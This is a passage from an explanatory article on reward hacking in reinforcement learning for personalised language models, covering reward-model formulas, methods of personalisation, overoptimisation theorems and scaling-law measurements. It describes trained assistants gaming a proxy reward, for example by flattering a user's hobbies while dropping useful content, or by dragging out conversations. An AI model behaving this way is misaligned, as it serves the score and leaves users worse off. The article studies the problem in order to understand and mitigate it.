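# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning for personalised language models

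## How a language model is trained on a reward learned from its users

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the score used to train a machine-learning system without improving what the score is meant to measure. It occurs in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for each, and shifts towards actions with higher rewards. Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers of chat assistants use reinforcement learning to bring the models' answers closer to what people prefer. Some developers also personalise the models, adapting their answers to an individual user's preferences, traits or needs. The reward is then an estimate of what one person wants, often based on a dozen or fewer of that person's choices. The estimate is partly wrong, in ways that depend on how the developers built it.

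### The training loop

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example without personalisation, in which the team trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They started with a model that already imitated human-written summaries. Hired labellers compared pairs of summaries of the same post and picked the better one. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons, known as preference data, and used them to train a reward model, which is a language model with a new output layer that gives a single number for a post and its summary. Finally, the original model wrote new summaries, the reward model scored each finished one, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the original model to make high-scoring summaries more likely.

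The model being trained is called the policy because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for choosing responses. The reference model is an unchanged copy from before reinforcement learning began, which developers keep to measure how much the policy has changed.

During PPO, the reward model scores outputs in place of the labellers, and its scores reflect their mistakes as well as its own. Even careful people disagree about such comparisons. On a subset of the Reddit task, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

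Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it, $r(x,y)$ is the score of a response, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$. The function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when the two scores are equal, 73% when $y_1$ scores 1 higher than $y_2$, and 95% when it scores 3 higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities.

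The policy then pursues this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The policy is $\pi$ and the reference model is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score over prompts $x$ and the responses $y$ that the policy writes to them. The second term is the KL penalty, which subtracts $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over the policy's own responses. The divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model. If the policy is 100 times as likely as the reference model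 to write a certain response, the logarithm is about 4.6, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty lowers that response's reward by 0.46.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, where there is at least some reason to trust its scores.

### One reward model for everybody

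The Bradley-Terry formula has no variable for the person choosing, which does little harm if everyone wants roughly the same thing. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) consider users whose preferences differ, such as some who want detailed answers and others who want concise ones.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 users prefer concise answers and 20 prefer detailed ones, and each user picks the preferred kind nine times out of ten. The true score gap in favour of the concise answer is then $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ for the large group and $-2.2$ for the small one. A shared reward model is trained only on the pooled choices, in which the concise answer wins $0.8\times0.9 + 0.2\times0.1 = 74\%$ of the time, so it learns a gap of $\ln(0.74/0.26) \approx 1.05$. Reinforcement learning on that reward makes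 answers shorter for everybody, including the 20 users who prefer detailed ones. More comparisons from the same population would not help, because 1.05 is the correct fit to the pooled data. If the two groups had 50 users each, the fitted gap would be zero and the reward would favour neither kind of answer.

The shared reward model also loses information about how strongly users prefer an answer. Suppose the 80 prefer the concise answer only mildly, with a gap of 1, while the 20 find it nearly useless, with a gap of $-6$. Averaged over all users, the concise answer is 0.4 points worse. But it still wins 58.5% of the pooled comparisons, so the shared reward model scores it 0.34 higher.

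The remedy is to let the score depend on the user as well. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, write the personalised reward as $r(x,y\mid z)$, where $z$ is the user profile, meaning whatever represents the user in training. The formula otherwise stays as it was:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1\mid z)-r(x,y_2\mid z)\big)$$

All the difficulty now sits in $z$, and in whether the scorer makes proper use of it.

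### A scorer that takes the profile as input

The simplest approach is to put a description of the user in the reward model's prompt. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works when the description is correct. It uses synthetic users whose choices follow known rules, such as always choosing the more honest of two responses, and gives the reward model a sentence stating the user's actual priorities. With two types of user, the reward model picked the preferred response in 69% of held-out pairs, compared with 58% for a single Bradley-Terry model shared by all users. With four types, the figures were 71% and 54%.

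This kind of reward needs a profile for every user, together with comparisons from users whose profiles differ. Errors can arise because the profile is out of date or omits something relevant to the question, or because the scorer gives an accurate profile too little weight. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) prompted one reward model with 1,000 different personas and had it choose among eight good answers to each question. For close to 90% of the questions, it chose the same answer for a majority of the personas. The team also simulated users by giving each one a different weighted mix of ten reward models. A majority of these users favoured the same answer for only about half of the questions. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that the simulated users resemble real people, so the comparison does not show how much the personas' choices should have differed. It does suggest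 that adding a persona to the prompt changes the scores less than one might hope.

Often nobody has written a profile of the user, so developers paste the user's earlier choices into the scorer's prompt instead. To test how scorers use these choices, Wang and colleagues swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" on past pairs, so that the history described a user with the opposite tastes. The scorers did not change 86% of the predictions they had previously got right. They did use the history, though, because adding it raised accuracy on one dataset's training data from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models rely on shortcuts, such as the topics of a user's earlier questions, and make little use of which answers the user liked.

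### A learned vector, a set of weights or a summary

Other methods compress a user's past choices into a compact profile and train the compression along with the scorer.

Variational preference learning, the method of Poddar and colleagues, turns a user's choices into a vector, a list of numbers with no preset meaning. An encoder network takes in a few comparisons that one user has answered and outputs a probability distribution over vectors. The scorer takes a vector from that distribution together with a response. The two networks train jointly on an objective that rewards predicting the user's other choices and penalises moving the distribution far from a fixed starting distribution. At deployment, a new user answers between two and eight questions from a fixed survey. A policy can then train on $r(x,y\mid z)$ with many different vectors $z$, so that it needs no retraining for a new user.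 Poddar and colleagues trained such policies for simulated robots, but for language models they trained only the reward model.

The method needs several comparisons from each annotator, with a record of who made them. It places a new user's preferences using only a few answers, so noise in those answers can cause errors. In one test, the method still beat a shared reward model when a quarter of the answers were flipped, but did no better than one when half were flipped. Another source of error is that the rewards for different user vectors can end up on very different scales. If a user always chooses consistently, a score gap of 50 fits the choices about as well as a gap of 10. Users whose rewards are on a larger scale then dominate the training of a common policy. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced the raw score with the probability that a response beats other responses in the data,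 which always lies between 0 and 1.

Reward factorisation gives the profile a simpler form. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that every user's reward is a weighted sum of a few base rewards that all users share:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_i^{\,j}\, \phi^{\,j}(x,y)$$

Each base reward $\phi^{\,j}$ scores a response on one learned dimension, $J$ is the number of dimensions, and $\lambda_i^{\,j}$ is the weight that user $i$ puts on dimension $j$. One dimension ran roughly from concise to elaborate, and another from informal to formal. Once the base rewards have been learned, only a handful of weights have to be estimated for a new user, and about ten answers are enough for a useful estimate. The program picks each question to reduce uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. Fifteen questions chosen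 this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the method on 28 volunteers, who each answered 15 comparisons to set the weights and then judged 15 more. The volunteers preferred the personalised response to the default answer of OpenAI's GPT-4o 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This stage involved no reinforcement learning because the method steers a finished model as it generates an answer, but the reward it infers could also be used in training.

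Learning the base rewards requires many users' opinions on the same pairs of responses. Little such data exists, so the team used language models to simulate most of the annotators. No weighting of the base rewards can express a preference that those simulated annotators never showed. For users whose preferences the base rewards can express, the remaining error comes from inferring their weights from ten or fifteen answers.

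Nam and colleagues use a language model, the summariser, to turn a user's past conversations into a short text profile of that user's preferences. A reward model then scores responses with this profile in its prompt. They train the summariser by reinforcement learning too, with the reward $\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}\mid z)-r(x,y^{-}\mid z)\big)$, where $z$ is the summary, $y^{+}$ is the response the user chose and $y^{-}$ is the one the user rejected. This reward is higher when the summary helps the reward model predict the user's choice. They alternate between training the summariser and training the reward model, keeping the other fixed each time.

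The data can be ordinary conversations, without labels on the user's earlier messages, though training still needs some pairs of responses where the user's choice is known. A summary can miss the preference that matters. In a test where users differed only in liking cats or dogs, a summariser without this training described one user as preferring short, factual information. With two types of user, the trained summariser did as well as the true description. With four, it reached 62% accuracy, compared with 71% for the true description, and the gap is roughly what the summaries left out. Real people's choices were harder to predict. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and some 20 language models, the method predicted known users' choices in a new conversation 62.9% of the time, compared with 59.8% for a shared reward model. The personalised methods did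 poorly on people absent from the training data.

These accuracies depend heavily on the set-up. Poddar and colleagues report about 75% for variational preference learning on the benchmark with two types of user, where a shared model scored 50%. Nam and colleagues ran Poddar's code with a different language model and got 58%, the same as the shared model in their own test. One possible reason for the difference is that Poddar and colleagues drew each user's example answers from a small fixed pool of questions, which makes it easier to tell the two types of user apart.

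### A reward for identifying the user

A chat system may start with no information about a new user and have to gather it through conversation. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, reward the policy for gathering this information. They assume that each user has a hidden type $u$, such as a student's learning style, that stays fixed during the conversation. A separate model computes a belief $b_t$, which assigns a probability to each possible type after turn $t$, and updates it after each user reply using Bayes' rule or an approximation to it. For example, if a student is initially equally likely to learn best from stories or from exercises, a reply that is four times as probable from someone who learns best from exercises changes the belief from 50:50 to 20:80.

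On top of the ordinary reward, the policy receives a bonus at every turn:

$$\gamma\,\phi(b_{t+1}) - \phi(b_t)$$

The function $\phi$ scores how good a belief is, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. If $\phi$ is the probability assigned to the correct type, the student's reply adds a bonus of nearly 0.3.

Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that a bonus of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, because each turn subtracts what the previous turn added for the same belief, such as $\phi(b_1)$. Over an endless discounted conversation, only $-\phi(b_0)$ is left, and the policy has no influence on its initial belief. In a conversation that stops after $T$ turns, a term $\gamma^{T}\phi(b_T)$ also remains, so the guarantee can fail unless the designer sets that term to zero. The theorem doesn't cover a bonus that rewards the belief itself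 at every turn without the subtraction. It also doesn't establish which policy training will reach, only which policy is best.

Rewarding a model for correctly identifying a user's type requires knowing that type, which developers seldom do for real people. Wan and colleagues used language models to simulate users with assigned traits. Errors can arise if the list of types leaves out something that matters about a person, if the belief model infers a trait that a reply does not show, or if the simulated user reveals its traits in ways that people do not.

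### A reward from users' own reactions

A company with a large chat service can learn from what its users do instead of using labellers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press on a response to add a heart, the "Love" reaction. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the probability that a response receives a heart, given up to ten turns of the conversation. Users see one response at a time, so each example is labelled heart or no heart, unlike the pairwise comparisons used to train a Bradley-Terry model. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with users returning. When the share of hearts on a person's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher.

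The reward model takes only the conversation as input, not a stated user profile. It is user-dependent in a weaker sense than the methods above, because it is trained on its users' behaviour but learns a single pattern, shared across all of them, for which responses receive a heart.

Such data are easy to collect and need no survey, but only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. The training set treats all the rest as negative examples, although most people who leave no heart have expressed no opinion. Hearts are also more common in some kinds of conversation, including companionable chat with the AI, recommendations and help with personal writing, and people often use them to close a conversation warmly. Because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, the reward model sometimes gives low scores to refusals that were right. Filtering the data helped only a little, so Han and colleagues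 relied on a separate reward model for safety to counteract this.

### When the score rises and the service does not

Suppose an assistant is being trained on a personalised reward, and a user whose profile lists climbing and baking asks how to dispute an electricity bill. In the preference data, responses that mentioned a person's interests tended to win because they also gave better-fitting advice, so the reward model has learned to reward the mention itself. The table gives invented scores for four stages of training. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, and the true reward is how well the response serves the user, which nobody observes directly.

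| The assistant's answer | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model: a sound general plan | 5 | 5 |
| The same plan, pitched at what the user already knows | 6 | 6 |
| The same again, with a remark that disputes, like climbs, need planning | 8 | 6 |
| A warm paragraph on climbing and sourdough; the deadline for complaints has dropped out | 10 | 4 |

Personalisation is meant to produce the change from the first answer to the second. Reward hacking starts with the remark about climbing, which raises the proxy reward without raising the true reward. Overoptimisation is training past the point where further gains in the proxy reward lower the true reward, which happens here between the third answer and the fourth. The fewer choices a user has made, the less data there is to correct a reward model that has learned to reward the mention of climbing instead of the help.

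Formal definitions draw the line in different places. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The condition is so strict that, when the policy may be any random rule for choosing actions, an imperfect proxy meets it only in trivial cases where one of the two rewards is constant. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask for less. They start from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, which is a fair description of a reward model that works tolerably on ordinary answers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives their condition for calling it hackable as a formula:

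$$J_r(\pi^{*}_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$J_r$ is the expected true reward, $\tilde r$ is the proxy, and $\pi^{*}_{\tilde r}$ is the policy that scores highest on the proxy. By that standard, the fourth answer counts as reward hacking because its score of 4 is below the reference model's 5, but the third answer does not. The wider definition includes both. This matters for personalisation, where a likely failure is an answer that looks tailored but is no better than before.

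Training can also give poor results when the reward is accurate. For example, a tutoring assistant might receive an accurate score of how much the student learned, but only once, at the end of a long conversation. That score provides little information about which of the assistant's early questions mattered. Wan and colleagues point out that the policy may also converge on a style that suits the majority of students without exploring styles that would suit the others. In that case both the proxy reward and the true reward stay low, and the remedy is more exploration or more frequent feedback. In the hobby case the proxy reward rises and only the true reward lags, so a more powerful optimiser would make the problem worse. A rising training curve doesn't show which gains benefited the user. Identifying them requires a measure of the true reward from outside the training loop, such as the user's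 own side-by-side comparison of answers.

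## Theory: why a reward estimated for one user is easy to exploit

Training favours responses with high scores, and the reward model tends to overrate those responses. The less data a developer has about a user, the more the gain in score is likely to overstate the real benefit to that user. Depending on the kind of error in the reward, the user may benefit less than the score indicates or end up worse off.

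### The highest of sixteen scores

The effect appears even without reinforcement learning. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the reference model generates $n$ responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Suppose the true reward $V$ of these responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy reward is $U = V + X$, where the error $X$ is independent of $V$ and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$, so $U$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$.

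The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, so the winner's expected proxy reward is $1.77\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$. Only part of that is real. The expected true reward of a response with score $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = \frac{u}{1+\tau^2}$$

because the true reward accounts for a share $1/(1+\tau^2)$ of the variance in the scores. The winner's expected true reward is therefore $1.77/\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$. With 1,000 responses to choose from, 3.24 replaces 1.77 in both formulas.

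| Standard deviation of the error | Best of 16: proxy reward | Best of 16: true reward | Best of 1,000: proxy reward | Best of 1,000: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

When the reward model is noisier, the highest-scoring response gets a higher score but is a worse response. If two users differ only in how many choices they have made, the score can rise faster during training for the user with fewer choices, even though that user benefits less. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove the formula for the expected true reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They call the effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

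A developer who knew $\tau$ could divide every score by $1+\tau^2$ and remove the false optimism. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the general version of this correction in a proof. If the proxy reward of each response equals its average true reward given all the data, the expected proxy and true rewards are equal for any policy based on those data. But when all the responses are equally uncertain, the correction leaves their order unchanged, so the same response ranks first and is still worth 0.79. The developer also has to know how large the error is, and a standard Bradley-Terry reward model gives a score with no measure of its uncertainty (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*). This is one reason to average over several reward models.

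### Errors that make the true reward fall

In every row of the table, choosing from 1,000 responses gives a higher true reward than choosing from 16. Independent, normally distributed error makes optimisation less efficient but never makes further optimisation harmful, so a decline in true reward requires a different kind of error.

One possibility is a rare but enormous error. Suppose a reward model is exact except for one response in 10,000, to which it adds a bonus of 100 to 1,000 points unrelated to quality. Among 100 responses, there is a 99% chance that none has the bonus, and the highest-scoring response has an expected true reward of about 2.5. Among 100,000 responses, about ten have the bonus. The response with the largest bonus then scores highest, and its expected true reward drops back to about zero.

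This example imitates a heavy-tailed error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a>0$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty gives no protection against such errors. Their construction takes the reference model and raises the total probability of responses with a proxy reward above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the expected proxy reward when $t$ is large. The KL divergence it costs is roughly

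$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}$$

If $P(U>t)$ falls as $t^{-3}$, then with $c=10$ and $t$ equal to one million, the policy gains 10 points for a divergence of about 0.0003. It changes only one response in 100,000, so the user's average true reward barely changes. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a gain of 10 points requires a divergence of at least 50.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find one. A bounded reward, such as the 0-to-1 score in variational preference learning, rules them out, but it can also hide real differences. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading program with clipped rewards would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

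They also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for token sequences with very high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it for 1% of responses would produce a divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They searched only a tiny part of the possible sequences, but they found no sign that heavy tails are the usual cause of reward hacking in language models.

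Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that the error depends on the true reward. They prove that if the error is independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper bound, the true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed. This guarantee fails if the error depends on the true reward, even if the error averages zero at every level of true reward. In one of their examples, the proxy is exact except for responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, where it adds random error with a standard deviation of 2. The very highest proxy scores then go almost entirely to mediocre responses with large positive errors, whose true reward cannot exceed 1.

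Gao and colleagues describe a more familiar way for the error to depend on the response. If longer answers were always better in the preference data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Training then produces answers longer than any in the data, past the point where extra text helps. The reward model's scores keep rising with length, so its error grows too.

### When a user's weights are wrong

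A mistake about a user's tastes also produces dependent error, because it affects the score of every response in the same way. The effect is easy to calculate with reward factorisation, which scores a response as a weighted sum of shared features. Suppose one feature measures how much practical detail a response gives, and another measures how often it refers to the user's own life. The user wants detail and mildly dislikes personal references, so the true weights are $w=(1,\,-0.5)$. In the few choices this user has made, the more detailed response was also the more personal one, and the fitted weights are $\hat w=(0.8,\,0.6)$. The reward model therefore overrates personal references by 1.1 points per unit, and training can keep raising the score by adding more of them.

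Assume that the policy can change both features equally easily. The proxy reward then rises fastest along $\hat w$, and a step of length 1 in that direction changes the features by $(0.8,\,0.6)$:

$$\text{proxy gain}=0.8^2+0.6^2=1.0,\qquad \text{true gain}=1\times0.8-0.5\times0.6=0.5$$

A step of the same length along the true weights would be worth $\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2}\approx1.12$. The score is twice the benefit the user gets, and that benefit is less than half of what was possible.

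The true gain is positive as long as the angle between the true and fitted weights is below 90 degrees. Here the angle is 63 degrees. If the fitted weight on personal references is more than twice the fitted weight on detail, the angle exceeds 90 degrees and the true gain is negative. With fitted weights of $(0.4,\,0.9)$, for example, the first step already makes the user slightly worse off.

In this simple model the true reward rises or falls steadily, but real preferences usually have limits. A user who wants detail, for example, doesn't want forty pages of it. Suppose that a change of length $s$ also reduces the true reward by $0.1s^2$. With the correct weights, the true gain is $1.12s-0.1s^2$, which peaks at $s\approx5.6$. With the mistaken weights, it is $0.5s-0.1s^2$, which peaks at $s=2.5$ and returns to zero at $s=5$. If a developer sets $s\approx5.6$ for everyone because it suits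 well-understood users, the user with the mistaken weights ends up 0.33 points worse off than with the untrained model. A limit on optimisation that is safe for the average user can therefore be too loose for a user with a poor profile.

### Why a proxy that cannot be hacked is so rare

A theorem by Skalse and colleagues on unhackable proxies mostly rules out finding a proxy that is imperfect but harmless. The theorem depends on the fact that a policy's expected reward is an average, weighted by how often the policy takes each action.

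Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 0, 1.2 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 10. The proxy puts them in the correct order. A policy that always gives B has a true reward of 1.2 and a proxy reward of 1. A policy that gives A half the time and C the other half has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 5. Moving from B to the mixture raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the proxy is hackable even though it would correctly predict every choice between two responses. To rule out all such moves, the proxy must rank every mixture as the true reward does, which requires the spacing between the scores to be right as well as their order, and a dozen choices by one user provide little information about that spacing.

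The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. It covers any set of policies that contains a small region in which every action probability can vary freely. It therefore still applies if a developer considers only policies with a nearly maximal proxy reward, or only nearly deterministic ones. If a developer restricts training to a finite list of policies, a harmless imperfect proxy always exists, but a learned reward model is not guaranteed to be one.

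A cleaning robot with a finite list of options is a simple example. Suppose the robot can either clean or leave each of three rooms, and a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. In this example, a proxy can safely omit rooms only if together they are worth no more than any single room it includes. User profiles seldom come close to meeting this condition, since a short list of interests can leave out an illness, a deadline or a tight budget.

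Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked, and they call their definition arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if any harmful change of policy is possible, however unlikely training is to make it. In the example with three responses, the policy with the highest proxy reward always gives C, which is also the best response for the user. The definition in *Correlated Proxies* avoids this problem because it considers only the policy with the highest proxy reward.

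### What happened when researchers measured the curves

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published the standard measurement of overoptimisation in 2022. Tracking the true reward throughout training would have required an enormous number of human judgements, so they replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The team trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons, optimised policies from the GPT-3 family against the proxies, and measured the gold score as the policies changed.

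The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$ as the distance from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty. A larger $\alpha$ means a faster initial gain, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier and steeper decline. The best-of-$n$ formula has the same form as the curve for the user with the mistaken weights. Its gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The team chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

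Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the proxy and gold scores to ordinary selection on noise, which reduces the initial gain. They expect most of the decline in the gold score to come from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so the decline set in later. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller policy's. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though the team warns that this might depend on their settings.

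More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons brought no improvement, whereas training on 8,000 different ones did. No personalised system has 2,000 choices from each user, but the threshold applies to training a whole reward model, and methods such as reward factorisation estimate only a few weights for each user. In simulations by Shenfeld and colleagues, a separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as many answers as reward factorisation to reach the same accuracy.

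The gold model also had a single, perfectly consistent set of preferences. Real labellers are inconsistent and sometimes choose responses that only appear to meet their needs, which adds a source of overoptimisation that the experiment left out. Gao and colleagues caution that the proxy and gold models may have resembled each other more than a reward model resembles a person.

Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and uses GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. The evidence that the score rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence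 for one exact formula.

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues studied how the attainable true reward depends on the amount of preference data, a question that Gao and colleagues had left open. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could reach. This peak grew extremely slowly, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, that formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. A formula based on $\log M$ fitted that proxy almost as well, at 99.0%, but fitted the larger proxies less well. The pattern held when the team added realistic noise that changed about a third of the labels.

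They also derive an upper limit on the true gain. If the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{true gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows and $p$ is the probability that any given response suits the prompt. Data that cover only a few responses can identify only the best of those few, however far the policy moves. With $p=1$, ten comparisons limit the gain to about 2.5 standard deviations, and 300,000 comparisons raise the limit to about 5.2. Aouad and colleagues conclude that $K$ should grow with $\log(pM)$. Allowing less divergence wastes information in the data, and allowing more risks overoptimisation.

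By that rule, a policy trained on one person's ten choices should stay much closer to the reference model than a policy trained on everyone's. However, the numbers do not apply directly to personalised methods. The derivation assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, while personalised methods use shared features to generalise from a few answers to new responses. The experiments also used best-of-$n$ sampling and a calculation that approximates KL-penalised reinforcement learning, without training a policy. The gold model's scores were not quite normally distributed, though the formula still fitted.

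### Errors in shared features and errors in one user's weights

The published theorems and measured curves all concern a single true reward, with no user profile. The calculations below combine the weighted-sum reward of Shenfeld and colleagues with standard statistics and are not published findings.

Let $\phi$ be the true features of a response and $\lambda$ the true weights of one user, with $\hat\phi$ and $\hat\lambda$ as their estimates. The error in the response's score splits into two parts:

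$$\hat\lambda\cdot\hat\phi-\lambda\cdot\phi \;=\; \underbrace{(\hat\lambda-\lambda)\cdot\hat\phi}_{\text{error in this user's weights}}\;+\;\underbrace{\lambda\cdot(\hat\phi-\phi)}_{\text{error in the shared features}}$$

An error in a feature affects every user who gives that feature any weight. If the feature for practical detail actually measures length, the assistant will become long-winded with all users who want detail. A user's survey answers can't correct this, because they adjust only the weights. The feature itself can be corrected with data from the whole population. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the features on more users and more pairs of responses, predictions for new users kept improving.

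Errors in a user's weights shrink mainly as that user answers more questions. In the Bradley-Terry model, an answer gives the most information about a weight when the user is nearly undecided. Suppose the two responses in each question differ by one unit on a single feature. After $k$ such answers, the standard error of that feature's weight is at least about $2/\sqrt{k}$, so halving it takes four times as many answers. With ten answers divided equally between two features, each weight has a standard error of at least about 0.9. The mistaken estimate in the earlier example, 0.6 instead of −0.5, is therefore unsurprising for a ten-question survey.

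Under the same approximation, the chance that training will make the user with true weights $(1,\,-0.5)$ worse off from the first step is about 11% after ten answers and 0.6% after forty. If there are six features and the user doesn't care about the other four, the chance after ten answers rises to about 24%, because there are now fewer than two answers per weight. These percentages are rough, since the approximation is poor for so few answers, and a clever choice of questions or a good starting guess from other users' data would lower them. More features can describe a user more precisely but require more answers. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six features with 40 answers per user.

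An error in a shared feature is also easier for a developer to find than an error in one user's weights. It pushes many users' responses in the same direction, so a sample of conversations may reveal a common habit such as excessive length. Errors in individual users' weights might add unwanted jokes for one person and remove necessary detail for another. The average over all users can still improve while some get worse answers.

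## Dialogue experiments that reward the model for identifying the user

An assistant rewarded for identifying its user has some control over the evidence that determines its reward. Wan and colleagues tested several such rewards, called CURIO (Curiosity-driven User-modeling Reward as Intrinsic Objective). Some produced an assistant that adapted to its users, but others produced one that dragged out conversations or treated every user as the same type.

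### A teacher, a student and a classifier

The training involves four language models. The policy plays the assistant, and a second model, which does not change during training, plays the user. The third, a reward model, scores the whole conversation at the end, and this score is the extrinsic reward. The fourth is a classifier that reads the conversation after each exchange and assigns a probability to each type of user. The training program converts these probabilities into a bonus for that turn.

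In the main experiment, the policy plays a teacher who explains a topic to a simulated student. The student prefers either stories or hands-on activities, but neither the teacher nor the reward model that scores the finished lesson is given this preference. The classifier is a copy of Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google with 7 billion parameters. Its weights stay fixed, so if the teacher learns a kind of conversation that misleads the classifier, the classifier makes the same mistake for the rest of training.

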